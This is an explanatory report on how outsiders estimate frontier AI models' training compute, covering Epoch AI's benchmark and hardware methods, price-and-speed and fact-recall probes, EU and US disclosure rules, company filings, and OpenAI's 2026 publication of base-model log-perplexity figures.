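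That shows OpenAI could have beaten GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not that it chose to. OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, or kept training a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI argues that it had time for neither. Scaling up post-training takes a lot of specially prepared tasks and data, as well as many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's coding models, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. So, on this account, OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

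This argument about incentives is plausible, but little direct measurement supports it. Epoch AI doesn't give a chip count, training time or token count for GPT-5, and it describes the tenfold saving as a rough figure that is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark. The size of OpenAI's chip fleet doesn't reveal GPT-5's training compute either, because by 2025 the company had enough chips for a run larger than GPT-4.5's.

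The strength of Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 depends on how much smaller GPT-5's pre-training was. If OpenAI kept most of the tenfold saving, adding reinforcement learning as large as pre-training, which xAI claimed for Grok 4, would only have doubled GPT-5's total and left it far below GPT-4.5's. If GPT-5's pre-training was half the size of GPT-4.5's, reinforcement learning that again matched pre-training would have made the two totals equal. Epoch AI is therefore probably right that GPT-5 used less, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much less.

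The rise in research spending is much better established. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times independently verified. R&D expenses rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. These totals aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because a company's R&D expenses normally include salaries as well as compute. But the 2025 figure includes $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, which Zitron thinks was mostly for training models. If he is right, the projection of $9 billion was too low, especially since OpenAI was also renting from other cloud companies.

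Which model used more compute therefore depends on what is counted. GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more development compute.

Nobody can calculate GPT-5's development compute exactly, even with OpenAI's accounts. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tried to work out what GPT-5 had cost to develop, but found no clear way to decide whether to include research behind the earlier reasoning models o1 and o3, or failed experiments that didn't change how OpenAI trained GPT-5. As an illustration, they counted everything OpenAI spent on R&D in the four months between the releases of o3 and GPT-5, and got about $5 billion. That figure must include some spending on later models and must leave out much of the work on GPT-5, which was done earlier.

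### Training in more than one place

Estimates from satellite images are most useful when one site trains one model. Pre-training has usually taken place at one site because the chips have to exchange so much data. Pre-training updated Llama 3.1 405B's weights roughly a million times, or once every seven seconds. If two sites had each processed half of every batch, they would have had to exchange a correction for each of the 405 billion weights at every update. At two bytes per weight, that is 810 gigabytes every seven seconds.

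Developers can reduce this traffic, but Transformer describes training across several data centers as less efficient. In 2025, xAI's Colossus was thought to be the only single site big enough for a run of 1e27 FLOP, so any other company attempting one would have had to combine sites. An outsider would then need to know which sites took part, what share of each site's chips worked on the run, and how much the connections slowed it. Each site adds uncertainty, and the usual assumption of 30 to 50% utilisation may be too high.

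Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across data centers. The machines that generate rollouts send back only text. For most of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the rollouts for one update would have totaled less than 70 megabytes of English text, even if every rollout had reached the maximum length. The machines also need updated model weights, but they can work with a slightly outdated copy for a while. A developer can therefore update the weights in one data center and generate the rollouts in others.

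Generating rollouts is also the same kind of work as answering users, so the same chips can switch between the two. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware, and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. An outsider could therefore miss rollouts by counting only the chips at a developer's main training site, or by leaving out a data center because it mostly serves customers.

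### One pre-training run, several releases

Developers often build several products from one pre-trained model. Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 analysis that o1-preview, o1, o1-mini, o3-mini and the December preview of o3 all started from GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. It estimated that each added 1 to 30% of its base model's compute. For other products built from GPT-4o, such as its image generator and a version that operates a computer, it estimated 1 to 100%.

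A model's training compute normally includes all of its base model's pre-training, since that run produced most of the model's weights. When several releases share a base model, each one's total includes the same pre-training, even though the chips did it only once. If five releases share a base model and each adds 10% to its compute, their totals add up to 5.5 times the base model's compute, while the chips performed only 1.5 times that amount. Denain and Wu counted each shared base model once when they worked out what companies had spent on final runs. Someone trying to divide a company's chip capacity among its models would first have to know which releases share a base model.

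A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it has a new base model. Sevilla and colleagues had assumed that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, used the same base model as GPT-5. They later concluded that it might use a different one, because it had a later knowledge cutoff and OpenAI had reportedly built it on a new architecture. If the two models share a base model, GPT-5.2 may have required only some additional post-training. If they don't, OpenAI carried out another full pre-training run during 2025. The company's chip count is consistent with either possibility.

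## What can a released model reveal about its own training compute?

Anyone can send questions to a released model, even a closed one, and record its answers, speed and price. Outsiders can roughly estimate the model's total training compute from its benchmark scores. Prices, speeds and tests of obscure facts help them estimate its number of parameters, and tests of how recent its knowledge is can suggest which releases share a base model. None of these methods measures the number of training tokens or the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL).

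### Reading compute off benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. An outsider can therefore fit a curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known, then use it to estimate another model's compute from its score.

Epoch AI collects scores on many benchmarks, both for models with known training compute and for the models whose compute it wants to estimate. These benchmarks, such as MMLU and GPQA, are sets of exam-style questions. For each benchmark, Epoch AI plots the known models' scores against their training compute and fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. This shape suits benchmarks because scores start near the level of guessing and can't go above 100%. Epoch AI then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score, and takes the median of these estimates across benchmarks.

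The estimate depends on which models are used to fit the curve. Better algorithms and data let newer models reach the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the compute of newer ones. To estimate compute for the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI fitted the curve only to models that scored at least as well for their compute as the Llama 3 family. It chose not to use this method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others, and the curve would probably have overestimated its compute.

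In January 2025, Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere, and used the method to estimate 11 missing figures, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It left these estimates out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most of its others. Including them in the comparison made no noticeable difference to the main results.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 3.6e25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second figure has a little independent support. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and 3.6e25 falls within the range Epoch AI derived from similar comments about Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

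To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the fit and estimated them as if their compute were secret:

| Left out of the fit | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5 times too low |
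| Whole Llama 3 family: smallest model | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Whole Llama 3 family: middle model | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Whole Llama 3 family: largest model | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 times too high |

Across all the data, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. That is a good result for a method that needs only scores from the developer. However, only one model in the table, Llama 3.1 405B, used more than 1e25 FLOP, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy at the frontier. The test could also only use models from developers who disclose their compute, and closed developers may be more or less efficient.

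GPT-4.5 may be an example of this problem, because estimates of its training compute based on its scores are lower than those based on its hardware. A base model's log-perplexity (its average error in predicting the next token of held-out text) is a more direct guide to pre-training compute, but outsiders usually can't measure it for closed models.

### Why reasoning models break the curve

The fitted curve applies only if the unknown model was trained in much the same way as the known ones and spends about as long reasoning before it answers, and reasoning models meet neither condition.

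OpenAI's o1 shows how large the error can be when training compute is inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which is o1 set to think for longer. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and that its reasoning training added less than 10% to the compute used for GPT-4o's pre-training. OpenAI has confirmed neither point.

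Someone who ignored the change in training methods would have attributed these gains to an enormous increase in compute. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* found that, above 1e24 FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 29-point gain would take about 260 times as much compute. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o by 260 gives 1e28 FLOP for o1, or 20 times the figure for Grok 4. The same trend implies that GPT-4o would have gained about half a point if OpenAI had instead used 10% more compute for pre-training.

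The error is hard to correct because its size varies. The factor of 260 implied by GPQA Diamond is far above the roughly tenfold reduction in pre-training compute that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning techniques in general. The score also depends on how long the model thinks and whether it can use tools, neither of which affects its training compute. Researchers could in principle fit a new curve to reasoning models alone, with a fixed amount of thinking. But they would need many reasoning models with known RL compute, and in the few published cases, models achieved good scores with very different amounts of it.

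Epoch AI's database has a field for the estimation method, so users can exclude benchmark-based compute estimates from studies of how compute affects capability. Including them would make those studies circular.

### What price and speed say about size

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory, so large models are slower and more expensive to run than small ones. Suppose the chips serving one copy of a model can together read 4,000 gigabytes per second, and a user receives 50 tokens per second. The chips can then read at most 80 gigabytes for each token. That allows for 80 billion active parameters if each takes up one byte, or 160 billion if the developer has compressed them to half a byte. (Some techniques produce several tokens per reading, which would raise the limit.)

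Serving many users at once lowers the cost per token but usually slows the service for each user. A model that is both fast and cheap is therefore probably small.

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used this reasoning to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI was serving it at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at up to about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model to calculate the cost of serving GPT-4, and smaller versions of it, at different speeds on Nvidia's H200 chips, which he priced at $3 per hour. From GPT-4o's speed and price, he estimated that it was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters in total, though he said this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

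Erdil estimated, on weaker evidence, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion parameters. Anthropic served it at about 60 tokens per second and charged $15 per million output tokens. A company with a very well optimised setup might just have managed to serve the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. Erdil assumed that Anthropic was making a healthy profit on each token, so he concluded that Sonnet was smaller than the original GPT-4.

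This method uses prices and speeds, which are public and hard for a developer to fake. A company can sell a small model at a high price, but it can't serve a huge one quickly and cheaply for long without better hardware or large losses. But outsiders have to guess the profit margin, the type of chip, the number of users served at once and the number of bytes per parameter. A newer chip can make a large model as fast as a small one was on older hardware. Erdil's figures also depend on GPT-4 having 1.8 trillion parameters, a number OpenAI has never published, and he didn't report testing the method on models of known size.

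An outsider needs the number of active parameters to use the compute formula, but can't isolate it from a model's price and speed. When a provider serves many users of a sparse model together, their tokens pass through different parts of the network, so the chips read most of the weights. Erdil's estimates of GPT-4o's total parameters come from scaling down GPT-4 as a whole, and they don't show what share of GPT-4o's weights is active.

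### Counting obscure facts

The number of obscure facts a model can recall is evidence of how many parameters it has. A fact such as the year a small museum opened can't be calculated like a sum, so it has to be stored in the model's weights. Studies put a language model's storage capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) turned this idea into a test of 1,400 questions. Many ask for the founding year of an institution, or for a computer scientist's field and one of their papers. Li sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty using six models, from one with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question belongs to the third level if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh level contains the questions that all six got wrong. In the revised version of the paper,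 a model's score is its share of correct answers, averaged over the levels.

Li then fitted a line to 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. To test the line, Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%, and the 90% range is a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The largest errors included Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, estimated at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its actual size, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, estimated at 18 billion instead of 109 billion.

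Among sparse models, total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameter count explained only 41%. This makes sense if a model stores facts across all of its weights, but the compute formula uses the active parameter count, which the test tracks less closely.

The strongest argument for the test is that it becomes outdated slowly as training methods improve. Among open-weight models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about two percentage points a month, while Li found almost no change in knowledge of obscure facts. Better training methods have helped small models to reason, but apparently not to store more facts. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reanalysed the data from the first version of Li's paper in *Sanity-checking “Incompressible Knowledge Probes”*, and Li's finding held up in every variation they tried.

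The estimates for the largest closed models did not hold up. The first version put GPT-5.5 at 8.8 trillion parameters. It subtracted points for wrong answers but never let the score for a level fall below zero, although the text said otherwise. Small models guess a lot and would have had negative scores on the hard levels, so this rule raised their scores. That flattened the line relating score to model size, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model. When Sturb and LawrenceC removed the rule and 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions, their estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion.

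Sturb and LawrenceC also cautioned against treating their own figure as a confident estimate. Their version fits the models of known size less well than the original does, so it isn't clearly the right one. Li replied that he had produced the work with AI agents in about four days, without outside review, and that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". When he recalculated GPT-5.5's size using different scoring rules and sets of comparison models, his estimates ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters.

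The revised paper does not penalize wrong answers and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the comparison set has hardly any models above a trillion parameters and Li has to extrapolate well beyond them. In his earlier reply, scoring without a penalty had given 7.6 trillion.

Refusals also lower the estimates, because the test scores a refusal as if the model didn't know the answer. Without extended thinking, the estimate is about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's later models refuse to answer far more often, so Li treats their estimates as lower bounds and doesn't think the models shrank.

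### Which releases share a base model?

A language model's pre-training text stops at some date, called its knowledge cutoff. Developers often publish the date, but outsiders can also test it with multiple-choice questions about events on particular days. With eight options per question, a model that is guessing will be right one time in eight. If the accuracy of several releases drops to that level at the same date, they may share a base model. GPT-5.2's later cutoff was part of why Sevilla and colleagues changed their minds about whether it had the same base as GPT-5.

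Published and measured cutoff dates don't always match. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 5, but in informal tests its answers showed no more knowledge of recent events than those of Anthropic models with a cutoff around the start of the year.

A shared training-data cutoff is weak evidence that two models share a base model, because a developer can train a large model and a small one separately on the same text. Different cutoffs do not prove that the base models differ, because a developer can continue pre-training an old base model on newer text, which moves the cutoff without a full new run.

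Li's second test compares the mistakes of two models. Independently trained models almost never give the same wrong answer about an obscure fact, and the median rate of agreement for pairs from different developers was zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions that both got wrong, as one would expect of two versions of the same weights. The rate was below 10% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This supports the view that GPT-5.2 has a different base model from GPT-5, although Li notes that heavy changes to an old base could also lower the rate.

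Each comparison between successive releases rests on only 7 to 71 questions that both models got wrong, and some results are hard to interpret. GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer to 38% of the 21 questions they both missed. They come from competing companies, so they are very unlikely to share a base model. The agreement could be due to training on the same synthetic data or to chance.

These tests can let an outsider reuse an estimate of pre-training compute for every release built on the same base, and avoid counting that compute twice in a company's total. Neither test gives the number of parameters or tokens. The cutoff also puts a loose upper limit on the training time in a hardware estimate. If the developer finished collecting text before it started training, the run can't have lasted longer than the time between the cutoff and the release.

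### GPT-4o: do the estimates fit together?

Outsiders have applied several of these methods to GPT-4o. Erdil estimated that it has about 200 billion parameters. Its score of 65.4% on Li's test corresponds to about 390 billion on the revised line, with a range of 120 billion to 1.2 trillion that includes Erdil's estimate.

They agree less well about how GPT-4o compares with GPT-4, which Erdil took to be about eight times larger. GPT-4 scored 68.6% on Li's test, which corresponds to only about 620 billion parameters, or 1.6 times GPT-4o's figure. This may be partly because a model stores more facts when it sees them more often in training. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 on less text for its size, as was common at the time, the test would underestimate its size.

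Benchmark scores put GPT-4o's compute at 3.8e25 FLOP. If it has 200 billion parameters and all of them are active, the compute formula implies:

3.8e25 ÷ (6 × 200e9) ≈ 32 trillion training tokens

About 32 trillion training tokens is high but possible, since the models in *ÜberWeb* were trained on up to 36 trillion. But if GPT-4o is a sparse model with only a quarter of its weights active, the figure rises to 127 trillion, which is hard to believe. With 50 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens, GPT-4o would have used 1.1e25 FLOP, less than a third of the estimate from benchmarks.

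Several explanations could reconcile the figures. GPT-4o could be larger than Erdil thought, or less sparse. OpenAI could have repeated much of its data. The benchmark estimate could also be too high, particularly if GPT-4o learned from a larger model, as Erdil suspected. He suspected the same of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Amodei has said that its training involved no larger or more expensive model.

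A reliable count of training tokens would remove much of the uncertainty about a model's training compute, but outsiders can't infer one from the model's size. Developers used to choose the number of tokens mainly to get the best model for a given amount of training compute, so it depended fairly closely on the number of parameters. Since 2023, as Erdil explains, they have trained smaller models on much more text to make them cheaper to serve. Llama 3.1 405B had about 39 training tokens per active parameter, and Llama 4 Maverick had about 1,300.

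If o1 did start from GPT-4o, all of this uncertainty carries over to o1. An outsider would also have to add o1's RL compute, for which OpenAI has published no figure.

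## Do laws, company filings and voluntary disclosures fill the gap?

The EU's AI Act gives European regulators the right to see how much compute went into a general-purpose AI model, but neither it nor the American laws aimed at frontier developers require the developer to publish the figure. Company accounts show total spending but don't break it down by model. In November 2026 OpenAI was unusually open in publishing the pre-training errors of 13 of its base models, but it did not say how much compute any of them had used.

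### What European regulators can see

Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that covers the training time and the computational resources used in training, for instance the number of FLOP. The developer must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request, and the officials must keep it confidential. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless their model poses a systemic risk.

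The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines tell developers to estimate total training compute before a large pre-training run begins, so the Commission may learn of a model months before its release.

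The regulator's figure should also be much more accurate than an outsider's. Under the guidelines, it should be within 30% of the true value, whereas estimates with Epoch AI's best grade can be off by a factor of 3. The AI Office could in principle determine the training compute of models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Epoch AI has no estimate. But providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the AI Office is not obliged to share what it learns.

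The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Being listed is a hint about a model's compute but doesn't prove that it passed 1e25 FLOP, because the Commission can add a smaller model for its capabilities or reach. A larger model may also be missing, because its developer can argue that it doesn't belong there. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, using a template that asks for the amount of text in broad bands. The highest band covers everything above 10 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would be in the same band as one trained on 60 trillion.

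### What American law asks for

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 1e26 operations, including their training activities, how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 1e20 operations per second, about the 16-bit peak of 100,000 H100s. The public would not have seen these reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

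California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 1e26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. A developer that releases a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require developers to disclose the compute total. If a developer said that SB 53 required its report, outsiders would learn that the model had exceeded the threshold. But the leading companies published similar documents before the law existed, so a report alone is little evidence that a model exceeded it.

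New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also sets its threshold at 1e26 operations. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act closer to California's law. Like that law, it regulates safety plans and incident reports but does not require a public compute figure.

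| Rule | Applies to | What the developer reports about compute | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | General-purpose models, with an exemption for open-source ones | Compute and training time | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU notification | Models above 1e25 FLOP | That the model meets the threshold | The Commission |
| EU summary of training data | General-purpose models | A broad band for the amount of text | Everyone |
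| Revoked US order | Models above 1e26 operations, and large clusters | Training activities and cluster capacity | The federal government |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 1e26 operations | Nothing beyond the threshold itself | Everyone, for the transparency report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models above 1e26 operations | Nothing beyond the threshold itself | Everyone, for the published safety plan |

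Even a regulator with full access has to decide what to count. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so the treatment of the rest hardly mattered. That treatment now matters more, because the rules differ on synthetic data and, in Epoch AI's view, leave out the compute used to build reward models. Epoch AI still sees advantages in compute as a regulatory measure, because developers allocate most of it before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and it allows comparisons between companies.

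### Building on someone else's model

Under the EU rules, a company may also need to know another company's training compute. A company that modifies an existing model takes on a developer's duties for it if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold, which is 3.3e22 FLOP (a third of 1e23) for an original model without systemic risk.

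Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company, has published enough about one of its models to show how this works. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how the company took Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further for legal, tax and news work. The final training run for the larger Thomson model lasted three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in GPU time. The team never had more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. A B200 has a 16-bit peak of about 2.25e15 operations per second, so the most the run could have used in that format is:

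368 chips × 21 days × 86,400 seconds × 2.25e15 = 1.5e24 FLOP

At full use, the cluster would have run for about 185,000 chip-hours, so a cost of $450,000 works out to $2.43 per chip-hour. That is a believable rental price, so the run probably used most of the cluster. Utilisation is harder to guess because the training included reinforcement learning. At 5 to 40% utilisation, the total would be between 7.5e22 and 6.0e23 FLOP.

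Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the most for any model in *ÜberWeb*, the rule of six gives 3.7e24 FLOP. The limit would be a third of that, 1.2e24 FLOP, and Thomson Reuters would be well under it. But if Thomson Reuters could not estimate Alibaba's figure, the limit would be 3.3e22 FLOP, and even the lowest estimate for its run would be more than double that. The company's legal duties could therefore depend on whether Alibaba had disclosed a token count, or whether someone could make a defensible guess.

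Chen and colleagues also give a total development cost of about $40 million, roughly 90 times the ceiling for the final run. This total covers staff, outside experts and suppliers as well as compute, and most of the money went on reusable research, infrastructure and experiments over a longer period. It is almost no help in estimating the FLOP used to train the released model, and a company's annual accounts have the same problem on a larger scale.

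### What investors learn

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish a prospectus, which in the United States is part of a filing called an S-1. Auditors check the historical accounts in it, and the company can be liable for misleading investors, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a launch presentation. But they describe the company's finances and seldom list the cost of a training run separately.

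The spending figures in Anthropic's S-1 allow only a rough estimate of its training compute. Based on amounts Tom's Hardware reported from the filing, Anthropic spent $6.57 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 for purposes other than serving customers. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, that would buy about 4e27 FLOP. Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and negotiates its own prices, so the true amount could easily be twice or half as much. If final training runs took 10 to 20% of that compute, roughly the share at OpenAI and Z.ai, all of Anthropic's final runs in those six months would total 4e26 to 8e26 FLOP. Anthropic could have used nearly all of that on one model or divided it among five.

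The MiniMax and Z.ai prospectuses went further and reported R&D compute separately, but Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of each final training run. A prospectus limits the total of such estimates but does little to narrow any one of them.

Selling shares can also make a company say less. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic is in a quiet period, when securities law discourages new statements about the business, until 14 December 2026. Publishing a technical figure soon after the sale could also lead shareholders to ask why the prospectus had left it out. This is a blogger's reading of the law, and Anthropic hasn't given it as a reason for saying less. But it is plausible that a listed company could face lawsuits over a figure that a private company could publish with only some loss of competitive advantage.

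From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal Anthropic data that investors have not seen, to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the German translation of METR's report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the data included measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each area. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. METR was free to publish its conclusions about risk, but it conceded that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than it would like because they couldn't examine the evidence.

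### OpenAI's 13 numbers

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It contains a chart of the log-perplexity of base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI measured them all on its own code, which it had kept out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that leading developers usually guard such numbers as trade secrets.

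*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains log-perplexity, also called the loss, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of this value over all the tokens in the test text. A loss of 0.99 means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was e^−0.99, or 37%.

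| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |

Pachocki published the numbers because he wants developers to agree on a level of log-perplexity that nobody will go beyond until they can understand and monitor their models better. Such a limit requires a common measure. Benchmarks go out of date as models saturate them, while researchers have been tracking perplexity since before GPT-2. He acknowledges that competitors can see from the numbers where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

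Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, responded by announcing that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same test set, which OpenAI had let Microsoft use. He said this was in the same range as the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. He called the scores directly comparable because the two companies' models split text into the same tokens. The comparison may still favour OpenAI slightly if its models were trained on other parts of the same codebase.

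Suleyman also said that companies with different tokenizers might have to report bits per byte:

bits per byte = log-perplexity × number of tokens ÷ (0.693 × number of bytes)

This measures the error over a fixed amount of text, so splitting the text into smaller pieces doesn't improve a model's score. Companies would also need a shared test set, since few will get access to OpenAI's code.

### From loss back to compute

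Outsiders could work backwards from the 13 numbers to training compute if they knew the constants of a curve like the one in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which relates a model's error to its training compute. But OpenAI hasn't published those constants for this test set, and Pachocki says that even OpenAI doesn't know the floor, the error that no amount of compute would remove.

The floor alone makes a large difference. Suppose that the error above the floor falls in proportion to compute^−0.05, close to what Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text, and that the loss drops from 0.91 to 0.80. The implied increase in compute is:

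with a floor of 0: (0.91 ÷ 0.80)^20 ≈ 13 times

with a floor of 0.4: (0.51 ÷ 0.40)^20 ≈ 130 times

A small change in the exponent would move both results a long way too.

Both calculations also assume that OpenAI kept using the same methods and the same kind of data, which it surely didn't. To measure the effect of such changes, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the best publicly known training recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of them. At a budget of 1e19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 44 times less compute than in 2019 to reach the same level. The factor may be quite different for frontier runs,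 which are tens of millions of times larger than these experiments, but there is no reason to expect it to be close to 1.

Patel and Han compared their models on a set of mostly multiple-choice benchmarks rather than on loss, because a model's loss on a fixed text depends on how closely its training data resembles that text. OpenAI's chart has this weakness. If the company put more code into its training data after GPT-4, its models' loss on code would have fallen even with no extra compute. Pachocki himself says that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

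The figures exclude post-training because OpenAI measures the base model before any reinforcement learning. Two models that share a base have the same log-perplexity, even if reinforcement learning doubled the compute used to train one of them. Pachocki lists this among the measure's limits, and notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. According to thezvi, the chart puts GPT-5.2 only slightly ahead of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress between the two must have come from work that log-perplexity doesn't measure.

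The figures are more useful for comparing two models from the same developer. The chart puts GPT-4.5 at about the level of GPT-5.5 and well ahead of GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out later. OpenAI's methods probably did not get worse during 2025, so the simplest explanation is that GPT-5.2's base model had less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. That fits Epoch AI's argument about GPT-5, which had rested mostly on incentives and timing. The support is indirect, because GPT-5.2 may have a different base model from GPT-5. Also, a small model trained on a very large amount of text can use a lot of compute and still have a fairly high loss.

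### What happened in 2026?

OpenAI's chart falls much more steeply at the end than in the middle. Two days after its release, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The first line falls by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and the second falls by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Cotra and Denain left out the newest point, which represents an internal OpenAI model.

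The loss fell unevenly in the period up to 2026. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell by 0.08, about as much as the slow fitted line falls over that whole period. Apart from GPT-4.5, the models after GPT-4 therefore contributed little to the decline until the sharp drop began. The factor of seven compares 2026 with a long period that included this near-standstill, so part of the apparent acceleration may be a recovery.

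gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises METR for leaving this explanation out. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. The company then solved the problem with a model code-named Spud, around March 2026, and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. It also had far more chips by then than its earlier base models had used, so it could make several larger runs in quick succession. gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough for another large run of three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, only that it is the explanation others have to beat.

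OpenAI gives a similar explanation. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI automating the work, though he adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Neither he nor gw says how much of the drop came from compute and how much from research. An outsider who attributed the whole drop to compute would overestimate the compute used in recent runs, perhaps by a large factor.

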